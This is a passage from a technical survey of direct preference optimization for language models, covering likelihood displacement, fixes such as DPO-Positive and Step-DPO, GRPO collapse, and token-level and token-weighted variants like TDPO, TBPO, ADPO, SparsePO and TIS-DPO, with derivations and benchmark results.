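The most worrying example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals ranked above other responses. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model ranked them.

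DPO was meant to raise the models' refusal rates but lowered them. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain this, because the preference data wasn't also designed to keep the models helpful.

Since the models already refused often, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. These pairs resemble the pair "No" and "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and responses that complied became more likely.

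Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They adjusted for length because longer rejected responses tend to have higher scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

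Filtering mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a clearer training signal, since a preference between two refusals gives the model little information about whether to refuse. But that can't explain why refusal rates dropped in the first place, because training only on pairs of refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs without any refusals.

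### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most direct remedy is to penalize a fall in the chosen response's probability. Pal and colleagues do this in DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin $u$ before computing the loss:

$$u - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero unless the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. In the Mars example with λ = 5, policy A's loss stays at 0.585, while policy B's rises to 0.753, which is higher than before training. The penalty adds a setting to tune and also blocks harmless displacement.

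Pang and colleagues instead add an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response, averaged over its tokens and weighted by a setting α:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The idea is about as old as DPO, since the survey by Liu and colleagues shows a similar term in two early methods, RRHF and SLiC-HF.

Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. These are the test accuracies after one round of training:

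| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Combining DPO with fine-tuning on correct solutions did much better than either alone. Fine-tuning alone made both correct and incorrect solutions more probable, while DPO alone made both less probable. Together, they raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones. Fine-tuning before DPO did not have this effect, so the likelihood term has to be applied during DPO. Three more rounds with newly sampled solutions brought accuracy to 81.6%.

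*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the likelihood term can outweigh the DPO term as training continues, because DPO's gradient factor shrinks as the margin grows while α stays the same. For a chosen response of 100 tokens with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the factor on each token starts at 0.05 for DPO and 0.01 for the likelihood term. At a margin of 5, DPO's factor has fallen to 0.0007, so the likelihood term is about 15 times as strong. The model then mostly learns to imitate the chosen responses and may overfit to them. The likelihood term also seems poorly suited to delta-learning pairs, whose chosen responses may not be worth imitating.

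Other methods change how the loss treats the two responses. *ACPO* (2026) studies models that also process images, in which the chosen reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined. Its loss acts mostly on the rejected response and keeps the chosen reward fairly steady. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few outlier tokens cause a significant part of displacement. This is plausible because a single token that falls from 50% to 0.002% lowers the whole response's log-probability by about 10. A regularizer aimed at such tokens kept the chosen responses' likelihood about constant during DPO.

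### Choosing different pairs

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged. Computing CHES scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset, so the main drawback is the discarded data, which came to at least 85% in the refusal experiment. Losing that much may be acceptable when pairs are easy to generate, but not when people have labeled each one.

Step-DPO constructs new pairs. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, start from the observation that a wrong mathematical solution often begins correctly. Their method keeps the correct steps as part of the prompt, and compares only what comes next. If $s_{<k}$ stands for the steps before the first error, the loss is DPO's with a correct next step $s_w$ and the erroneous step $s_l$ in place of the complete responses:

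$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

Building the dataset takes three stages:

1. The model solves problems step by step, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution's steps in order until the first error.
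3. The model writes new continuations from just before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

A right answer can follow from a wrong step, so the chosen steps may need checking too. Lai and colleagues produced about 10,000 pairs this way. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on 5,000 of them with Step-DPO raised its accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 55.8%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 61.7% to 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for DPO. At the smaller size, Step-DPO's lead over DPO is 40 of 5,000 test problems. The smaller model also did better with chosen steps it wrote itself than with corrections written by GPT-4, which brought it to only 55.1%.

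The main difficulty is finding the errors, which the method relies on people or GPT-4 to do. *Full-Step-DPO*, by Xu, Mao and colleagues, criticizes this dependence and objects that the method ignores every step except the first wrong one.

### Precise pairs and displacement

Pairs that isolate an error may also be especially prone to displacement. When two solutions to the notebook problem differ only in a final "19" or "18", DPO assigns credit perfectly. But the model predicts every token of both solutions from the same internal representations, so $S_w$ and $S_l$ are equal and the CHES score is zero, the highest possible score when the two sums have the same magnitude.

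The shared tokens cancel, leaving a comparison between two tokens, as with "No" and "Never". If the vectors for "19" and "18" are similar, the direction between them may favor some other number over "19". A rejected solution with different wording would probably score lower, but DPO would then also penalize its correct steps.

Step-DPO's pairs are less extreme because a step usually contains many tokens, but both steps in a pair still continue the same text. Lai and colleagues compare the methods by accuracy and reward margin. The margin can grow even when the preferred step becomes less likely, so these measures don't rule out displacement. Step-DPO's higher accuracy suggests that any displacement did little harm overall.

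### The same effect in online training

The problem can also occur when training on fresh samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) applied a single GRPO update to one mathematical problem at a time, starting from the original model each time. For many problems, the probability of the correct responses barely rose, and for some it fell. The correct responses gained least when the incorrect ones were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. Updating on only the correct responses usually raised their probability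 much more.

When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only on correct responses, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematical benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO, so the incorrect responses evidently contain useful information. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that seemed to harm the correct responses gave 41.9%. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO.

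The effect can be more severe in models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models with GRPO to answer factual questions. At first, rewards rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. The likelihood then declined slowly until about step 120. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

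The incorrect responses often began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of them had a first search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, yet GRPO penalized those searches along with the wrong answers. As the responses' likelihoods fell, the penalties had a larger effect, which lowered them further.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when the likelihood of a search or answer falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Training no longer collapsed, which supports the view that falling likelihood was a cause of the collapse. Across seven benchmarks, the relative improvement over plain GRPO was 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO was prone to collapse in this setting, so gains of that size are unlikely where training is already stable.

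## Rewriting the preference objective token by token

DPO adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in each response and compares the two totals. Several methods rewrite this objective with a separate term for each token, while training on the same preference pairs. The pairs record only which response was better, so each method has to assume something about how that preference relates to individual tokens.

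### Drift at each token

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that, under DPO, the policy diverges from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. They trained GPT-2-large on film reviews and, for each training response, summed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position.

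The KL divergence is not symmetric, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that its direction contributes to the uneven drift. RLHF penalizes the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over text sampled from the policy. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over text sampled from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy moves to 99% and 1%. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 and the forward divergence is 1.61. As the second token's probability approaches zero, the reverse divergence never exceeds 0.70, while the forward divergence grows without limit. A forward penalty therefore makes the policy less likely to drop tokens that had high probability under the reference model, which should keep its text more varied.

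### The objective of TDPO

Token-level DPO (TDPO) gives the policy a small optimization problem at every position. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The advantage $A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)$ is $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a) - V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$, where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)$ is the expected reward if the next token is $a$ and the reference model generates the rest, and $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the average of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)$ over the reference model's choices of $a$. In the token-level derivation of DPO, $Q^*$ is instead defined with the optimal policy generating the rest. TDPO's target is therefore the best choice of one token at a time, with the reference model finishing the response.

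The solution has the familiar form, and solving it for $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

In DPO, the partition function cancels because both responses share a prompt. In the token-level objective, every prefix has its own partition function, and the chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes, so the partition functions don't cancel in this way.

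Subtracting $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ solves the problem. It is an average of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the same prefix, so it contains the same $\beta \log Z(s)$. What remains of it is β times the average log-ratio over the reference model's tokens, which is minus the forward KL divergence:

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

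A term computable from the two models' probabilities replaces the unknown partition function. Using advantages instead of rewards is a form of reward shaping, so it does not change preferences between responses.

The notebook problem shows what the extra term does. With the same rewards and reference model as before and β = 1, TDPO's optimal policy gives these sums:

| Answer | Reward | Log-ratios | Forward KL | Total |
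|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, then 19 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 24, then 18 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.14 | −0.40 |
| 26, then a wrong price | 0 | −0.42 | 0.02 | −0.40 |

The log-ratios alone would rank one wrong answer above the other, although both have a reward of 0. With the KL terms, the totals differ exactly as the rewards do.

### Two versions of the loss

Let $u$ be DPO's margin, and let $D_w$ and $D_l$ be the forward KL divergences summed over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses. Substituting the advantages into the Bradley–Terry model gives the first version of the loss:

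$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}_1} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u - (\beta D_l - \beta D_w)\big)\Big]$$

One way to reduce this loss is to increase $D_w$, so training pushes the policy away from the reference model along the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues expected this to speed up training but preferred stability, so their second version blocks that part of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}_2} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\,(\beta D_l - \mathrm{sg}(\beta D_w))\big)\Big]$$

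The stop-gradient operator sg keeps the value of $D_w$ in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. $D_l$ still has a gradient, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model along the rejected response. Zeng and colleagues set α to 0.5 after finding that higher values, up to 5, made it difficult to raise the reward on film reviews.

If $D_w$ is 4 and $D_l$ is 10 for the earlier pair, with β = 0.1 and a DPO margin of 0.5, then TDPO₂'s margin is 0.2. This raises the loss from DPO's 0.474 to 0.598 and the pair's gradient factor from 0.038 to 0.045. The larger factor also increases the gradient on $D_l$.

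The gradient also shows how TDPO₂ restrains drift at a single token. Suppose the reference model gave a rejected token probability $q$ and the policy now gives it $p$. Apart from the pair's common factor, DPO pushes the token's logit down with strength $1 - p$. TDPO₂ pushes with strength

$$(1 - p) - \alpha\,(q - p)$$

For a token whose probability has fallen from 90% to 10%, this is 0.9 under DPO, 0.5 with α = 0.5, and −0.7 with α = 2. The negative value means the loss would raise the rejected token's probability again, which fits the difficulty with high values of α.

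The restraint depends on how predictable a token was for the reference model, not on whether the token made the response worse. All the log-ratios still enter the loss with equal weight. TDPO therefore controls drift at each token but doesn't identify which tokens led to one response being preferred over the other. It assumes that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. This assumption is easy to accept because any total can be split into token rewards, but for the same reason it doesn't determine which split is right.

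TDPO also takes more computing resources to run than DPO. The forward KL divergence requires the reference model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, so storing two numbers per pair is no longer enough.

### TDPO on dialogue

Zeng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. They also tested f-DPO, an earlier variant of DPO, with the forward KL divergence in place of the reverse one:

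| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Entropy measures the variety of 25 sampled responses. Zeng and colleagues define accuracy vaguely, as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen ones. They probably mean the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, as is usual in DPO experiments. If so, guessing would score 50%, and TDPO₂'s lead would show that it ranks existing responses better, but not that it writes better ones.

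TDPO₁, the version that follows from the derivation, improved accuracy by only 0.65 points over DPO. The other 7.25 points came with the stop-gradient and α, which Zeng and colleagues added afterwards, but TDPO₁ already had most of the gain in entropy. To check the quality of the writing, they had GPT-4 compare the models' answers on MT-Bench, and TDPO₂ had a higher win rate than DPO and PPO.

### A preference between tokens

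TDPO still applies the Bradley–Terry model only to whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, instead apply it at each position. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), compares the token at position $t$ of the chosen response with the token at the same position of the rejected one, each in its own context:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma(m_t), \qquad m_t = S(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})$$

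The score $S$ is $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the version called TBPO-Q and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in TBPO-A, both defined as in TDPO. For two responses of equal length, the sum of TBPO-A's margins $m_t$ would equal the TDPO₁ margin.

Because the two tokens follow different texts, their scores include a correction for the prefixes. In TBPO-Q, the correction is the difference between the partition functions, which a small network attached to the language model's last layer learns to estimate. If the chosen response was already ahead before position $t$, the correction increases $m_t$, and the next token gets less credit. TBPO-A uses the difference between the forward KL divergences and estimates each from a single token, which avoids a sum over the vocabulary.

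Let $R_t = e^{-m_t}$ be the odds under the current policy that the rejected token wins. Training moves $R_t$ toward the true odds. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the height of a convex function $h$ above its tangent at $R_t$, measured at the true odds. The divergence is zero only if the odds match.

No dataset records the true odds for tokens, so the derivation has to eliminate them. Multiplying the probability that the chosen token wins by the odds against it gives the probability that it loses. An average containing the true odds is therefore equal to an average over comparisons with the opposite outcome. Exchanging the two tokens then restores the original outcome and turns $R_t$ into $1/R_t$. The result is

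$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(h'(R_t)\,R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t)\Big)\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. This needs only the outcome of each comparison. The data supply an outcome for the whole response, and TBPO uses it at every position, so each token of the chosen response counts as the winner over its counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues object to describing this as copying the label, because each comparison depends on the text so far. The context and the correction do vary with position, but the label doesn't.

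With their default choice of $h$, each position contributes $(R_t + \log R_t - 1)/4$, which has no lower bound. However large $m_t$ becomes, the push on a token never falls below half its initial strength, whereas DPO's push fades to zero. Nguyen and colleagues trained for one epoch with a small learning rate and measured more varied text than DPO produced, so the persistent push may matter only in longer runs.

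They trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback. These are the average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | not tested | 68.4 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

Mathematics scores improved by more than the average. On the Llama model, TBPO-A scored 79.2% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% for DPO. Removing the prefix correction halved the average gain on that model. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs lowered TBPO's average to about 67.5, still above that of DPO trained on clean labels. TBPO took 41% to 54% longer to train than DPO. In the same tests, TDPO did better than DPO on Llama but worse on Mistral.

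### Moving the sum outside the logistic function

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, arrive at a simpler loss from a similar assumption. Their method, Autoregressive DPO (ADPO), gives every partial response a reward and models the preference between two responses as a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each position. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

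$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)\right]$$

DPO applies the logistic function to the sum over tokens. TBPO's loss has the same form, apart from its scaling and treatment of length, if $h$ is the function that corresponds to the logistic loss and the prefix correction is left out.

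ADPO has no prefix correction because Oi and colleagues define the rewards so that the partition function at every prefix is 1. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the preceding text. The corresponding step is harmless in DPO because both responses follow the same prompt. In ADPO, the two tokens follow different texts, so such a difference can change which token has the higher reward. TBPO scores lower without the correction, which suggests that omitting it hurts performance.

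ADPO can also compare longer pieces of text. It divides each response into the same number of segments and adds the log-ratios within each segment before the comparison. Using one segment gives ordinary DPO. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 64.4% with one segment, 64.3% with two, 66.7% with 128, 68.1% with 256 and 67.3% with 512.

With 256 segments, ADPO beat DPO on all four models tested, by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and by 1.4 to 3.0 points on a set of 500 harder problems. The gains on the harder set amount to only 7 to 15 problems. Training took at most 6% longer than with DPO. Oi and colleagues also found that ADPO made chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, the opposite of likelihood displacement.

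On AlpacaEval 2, ADPO's length-controlled win rate was 45.8%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so ADPO's lead over DPO is clear, but its lead over SimPO could be due to chance.

### Does the better response win at every position?

TBPO and ADPO both assume that the chosen response's token should beat the rejected response's token at the same position. This makes sense if the responses differ only in a final "19" or "18". It makes much less sense for the reworded notebook answers, whose opening tokens line up as follows if each word or symbol is one token:

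| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 6 | × | 4 | = | 24 |
| Rejected | Six | notebooks | cost | 24 | dollars |

At position 4, an equals sign has to be preferred to a correct intermediate result, although nothing about the quality of the two answers supports that comparison. TBPO also ignores every token past the length of the shorter response, so if a correct solution is longer than the incorrect one, its final answer may receive no training signal. ADPO avoids this problem by dividing each response into equal segments, but the segments needn't correspond in meaning either.

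The product of probabilities is also questionable as a model of human choice. If two responses of 100 tokens are equally good at every position, each comparison has probability 0.5, and their product is about $10^{-30}$. The product for the opposite preference is just as small, although one of the two responses must win. Rescaling the two products so that they add up to 1 gives

$$\frac{\prod_t \sigma(m_t)}{\prod_t \sigma(m_t) + \prod_t \sigma(-m_t)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t m_t\Big)$$

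This is the Bradley–Terry model for whole responses again. For ADPO's margins, it is exactly the probability in DPO's loss.

The new losses also favor spreading credit evenly across tokens, even when a single wrong number determined which response was preferred. DPO's loss depends only on the total margin, but ADPO's also depends on how that margin is divided among the tokens. For a response of 100 tokens with a total margin of 5, ADPO's loss is 68.6 if one token contributes the whole margin and 66.8 if each token contributes 0.05.

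The gains may therefore come from gradients that fade more slowly rather than from better credit assignment. In DPO, a large margin at a few tokens shrinks the gradient for all of them. ADPO scales the gradient at each position separately, so the other tokens still get nearly full-strength updates. Lowering β in DPO also delays the fading. In Oi and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, ADPO led at β = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but they didn't test DPO there at the common setting of 0.1.

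### Learning which tokens to count

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, keep the comparison between whole responses but let tokens count by different amounts. They start from TDPO's objective and multiply the KL penalty at each position by a weight, called a mask. In the resulting loss, the weight scales both the token's log-ratio and its KL term. The part with the log-ratios is

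$$\beta \sum_t m(s_{w,t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_t m(s_{l,t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}$$

where $m$ now stands for the mask. Small networks compute it from the reference model's internal representations, replacing negative values with zero so that some tokens drop out entirely. They learn together with the policy and play no part once training is over. One version shares a mask between the log-ratios and the KL terms, and another learns two separate masks. A simpler variant, MaPO, averages the reference model's activations at each position and learns no mask.

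SparsePO assumes that the reference model's representations indicate which tokens matter, and that response-level labels are enough to learn how to identify those tokens from the representations. The first assumption is plausible when a few words decide the preference, as with the tone of a film review. The second is more doubtful because the mask can reduce the loss without improving the policy, by emphasizing tokens whose log-ratios already agree with the label and suppressing the rest.

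The derivation also requires a token's mask value to depend only on the text before it. After "24 − 5 =", the mask can give the next token a high weight because the answer matters there, but the weight must be the same whether the token is 19 or 18.

The derivation of SparsePO's published loss divides by the mask, so it fails where the mask is zero, and the method does produce zeros. The loss also differs from TDPO's. TDPO adds the forward KL divergence on the chosen response to the margin and subtracts the one on the rejected response. SparsePO's formula uses the reverse divergence and the opposite signs, so it rewards the drift on rejected responses that TDPO was designed to restrain. The formulas differ even when every weight is 1, although Christopoulou and colleagues describe their loss as equivalent to TDPO in that case.

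In the experiment on film reviews, the separate mask for the log-ratios began with about 80% zeros, and this share fell as low as 20% during training. In one positive review, the mask picked out phrases such as "watch it again". MaPO reached higher rewards than DPO at moderate KL divergence, while SparsePO mostly allowed the policy to move further from the reference model.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On a set of difficult benchmarks, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data averaged 6.65 with a shared mask and 6.25 with separate masks, compared with 5.74 for DPO. MaPO averaged 6.45, between the shared-mask and separate-mask scores, so learning the mask brought no clear benefit. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 7.22, higher than any of the preference methods.

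For programming, Christopoulou and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder on correct and incorrect programs. With 100 attempts per problem, the model trained with the shared mask solved 64.8% of the problems in MBPP, the benchmark that supplied the training data, compared with 62.4% for DPO. On HumanEval, it solved 42.7%, compared with 46.3% for DPO. The masks for the log-ratios contained few zeros in this experiment. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that it is hard to tell which tokens make a program run correctly, since nearly all of its structure has to be right.

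## Token rewards and weights taken from another model

SparsePO learns its token weights together with the policy, so training can lower the loss by changing the weights without improving the policy. Several methods avoid this problem by keeping the weights fixed during training and getting them from a second model, or from the reference model under a special prompt. Reinforced Token Optimization instead trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's token rewards in reinforcement learning.

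### The weighted loss

Let $\ell_{w,t}$ and $\ell_{l,t}$ be the log-ratios of the tokens at position $t$ of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\omega_{w,t}$ and $\omega_{l,t}$ be their weights. The general weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \omega_{w,t}\, \ell_{w,t} - \beta \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\, \ell_{l,t}\right)\right]$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives DPO. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which is shared by all tokens in the pair, times the token's weight. Here $u$ is now the weighted margin.

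In the rejected notebook answer "Six notebooks cost 24 dollars, so with the coupon she pays 18", DPO starts by pushing down the correct "24" and the wrong "18" with the same factor of 0.05. Weights of 0.2 and 2 would change the factor to 0.01 for "24" and 0.1 for "18". The correct number would still lose probability, because a positive weight can reduce the downward push on a token in a rejected response but can't reverse it.

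A weight also scales β for its token. If the data fixed a token's reward advantage at 0.2, then with β = 0.1 the token's log-ratio would be 2 at a weight of 1, but only 1 at a weight of 2, so the most important tokens would stay closest to the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, admit that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that important tokens are also the most prone to over-optimization. In practice, each pair constrains only the total margin, and tokens with high weights get the largest updates, so they will usually move further from the reference model.

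### Comparing a better model with a worse one

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) derives its weights from importance sampling, which estimates averages over a target distribution using samples from another. This method multiplies each sample by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. If short answers make up half of the target distribution but a quarter of the data, each short answer counts double.

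The target here is an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, so treating tokens equally loses nothing. To motivate it, Liu and colleagues bound the chance that a chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. For two responses of 100 tokens with an expected gap of 0.2, the bound is 2% if each token's reward can vary by 1, and 37% if it can vary by 2. These figures are upper limits, and the proof assumes that token rewards are independent, which they rarely are in real text.

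The closest such dataset to the real one divides each token's probability in the data by

$$\omega = k\, e^{\mu r}$$

where $r$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. Suppose two tokens with rewards of 1 and 0 are equally common at some position in the chosen responses. With μ = 1, the better token would appear only 27% of the time in the ideal dataset, so importance sampling would count it less than the other. In the final loss, however, it counts 2.7 times as much. The reversal happens because the derivation divides the reward by ω and then solves for the reward, which moves ω to the other side of the equation. That step also assumes that ω is the same for every token that could appear at a position, although the formula makes it depend on the token. The derivation therefore gives little support to these particular weights, and the case for TIS-DPO rests on its experiments.

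To estimate a token's reward, TIS-DPO compares its probability under two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which leans toward good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans toward bad ones:

$$\omega_t = k\, e^{\mu c_t}, \qquad c_t = \min\left(U,\; \max\left(L,\; \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before the token. The formula clamps the logarithm to the range from $L$ to $U$, because importance sampling becomes unstable when a few weights are very large. Liu and colleagues set $L$ to −0.5, $U$ to 1.5 and $k$ to 1. They set μ to 1 for chosen responses, so that good tokens count more, and to −1 for rejected responses, so that bad tokens do. With made-up probabilities for the notebook problem, the weights would be:

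| Token | Under $\pi^+$ | Under $\pi^-$ | Clamped log of the ratio | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | 90% | 80% | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| "19" | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| "18" | 10% | 60% | −0.50 | 0.61 | 1.65 |

In a rejected answer, the wrong price now gets almost twice the weight of the correct intermediate result. The maximum weight is 4.48 in a chosen response but only 1.65 in a rejected one, so the method can shift emphasis toward the chosen response as a whole.

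Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the contrasting models. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model two instructions, such as "You are a harmless assistant" and "You are a harmful assistant". The second fine-tunes one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

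### What TIS-DPO gained

Most of the tests concerned safety. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and gave them harmful requests. A classifier, Llama Guard, judged whether each response was safe:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 84.3% |
| KTO | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| TIS-DPO, two prompts | 75.9% | 80.1% |
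| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Helpfulness barely changed. The gains extend beyond safety. A Llama 3 8B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 7.3 on MT-Bench with the DPO-based weights, compared with 6.6 with plain DPO.

The prompt-based weights had little effect, perhaps because other models had written the responses in the dataset. When Llama 2 generated its own training pairs, those weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% with DPO to 68.3%. The DPO-based weights still did better, at 81.3%.

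Training two extra models roughly triples the computation. Using the same amount of computation for three epochs of DPO brought Llama 2 to only 79.8%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The method was also less sensitive to bad labels than ordinary DPO. Swapping the responses in 20% of the pairs lowered the DPO-based version's score by 3.5 points and ordinary DPO's by 9.2.

It is less clear that the gain comes from finding the right tokens. Setting all weights to 1 gave 74.9%, about the same as DPO, while random weights gave 21%. But Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between $L$ and $U$, which, taken literally, makes a quarter of them negative. Negative weights would reverse the training signal on those tokens, which could greatly reduce performance by itself. Liu and colleagues don't report a fairer control, in which the estimated weights are shuffled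 within each response. This would keep the emphasis on chosen responses but remove the information about which tokens matter.

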